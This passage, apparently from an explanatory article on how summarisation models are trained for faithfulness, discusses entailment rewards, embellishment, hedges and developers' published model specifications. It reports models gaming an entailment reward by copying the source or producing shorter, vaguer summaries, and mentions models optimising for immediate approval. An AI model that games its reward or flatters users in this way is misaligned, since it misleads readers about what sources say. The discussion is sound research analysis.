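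The researchers examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training. Most of the changes were from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a specific statement with a broader one. In one case, a statement that Afghan forces had "repelled an advance" by the Taliban became a statement that they "have been battling" the Taliban, which removed the claim that the forces had succeeded but also made the sentence vaguer.

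### The cost of rewarding only faithfulness

A model rewarded only for entailment can score well in two easy ways. It can copy the source, since every sentence implies itself, or say very little, since a short, vague summary is hard to contradict. OpenAI's "smart copiers" had already learned to copy. Roit and colleagues' largest model avoided outright copying, though it used more of the article's own words, and its summaries became shorter as the penalty weakened. Their smallest model halved the length of its summaries.

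The raters' scores suggest that shorter summaries weren't worse for readers, at least with the largest model. But the reward only measures whether the source entails the summary, so it doesn't penalise added hedges, and a model trained this way could start understating claims instead of overstating them. For paraphrasing, a developer would need to reward entailment in both directions and also require new wording.

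Some readers do want a livelier text, and a model should be able to write one when asked. A request for a punchier version of the Leeds sentence might produce:

> Trouble sleeping? A short afternoon walk may help a little, according to a study of 240 office workers in Leeds.

This version is livelier because it opens with a question and addresses the reader, but it keeps the hedge, the small effect and the sample. A user who asks for drama may allow more, including some stronger adjectives. Those adjectives would be unrequested embellishment if the user had only asked for a paraphrase.

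Preference training can in principle teach a model to embellish only when asked, because the reward $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt $x$ as well as the rewrite $y$. The same flourish can raise the reward under one instruction and lower it under another. A penalty on every vivid word would ignore the instruction, as would Krasitskii and colleagues' discount for every emotional word. To check a remedy, researchers could give the model each source twice, once with a request for a paraphrase and once for a livelier version. A good remedy would reduce embellishment in the paraphrases without making the livelier versions dull.

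### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, from OpenAI (2025), says that a model paraphrasing, summarising, translating or correcting text supplied by a user "should only output material drawn from the user's own input". OpenAI wrote this rule for restricted and sensitive content, to stop models from adding dangerous details. Applied to an ordinary health page, the rule would forbid additions such as the office workers' sleepless years. It would do less to prevent the removal of a hedge such as "may", because removing a hedge adds no material.

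OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and reorganised it in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes guidance built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, which means faithfulness to what the user wants rather than to a source text. The two are the same when someone asks for a plain paraphrase. Honesty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The "may" in the Leeds study expresses the researchers' uncertainty, so a model could be truthful about its own uncertainty and still drop the word.

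*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which is what preference training should produce if the approval view is right. The passage also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. A model that followed this advice wouldn't liven up a text on the guess that its user would enjoy it. But OpenAI has also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, which leaves more to the model's judgement and therefore to its training.

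*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. The same caution applies to OpenAI's Spec. To learn whether a written rule reduces embellishment, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with the rule and one without, and compare their rewrites of the same sources.
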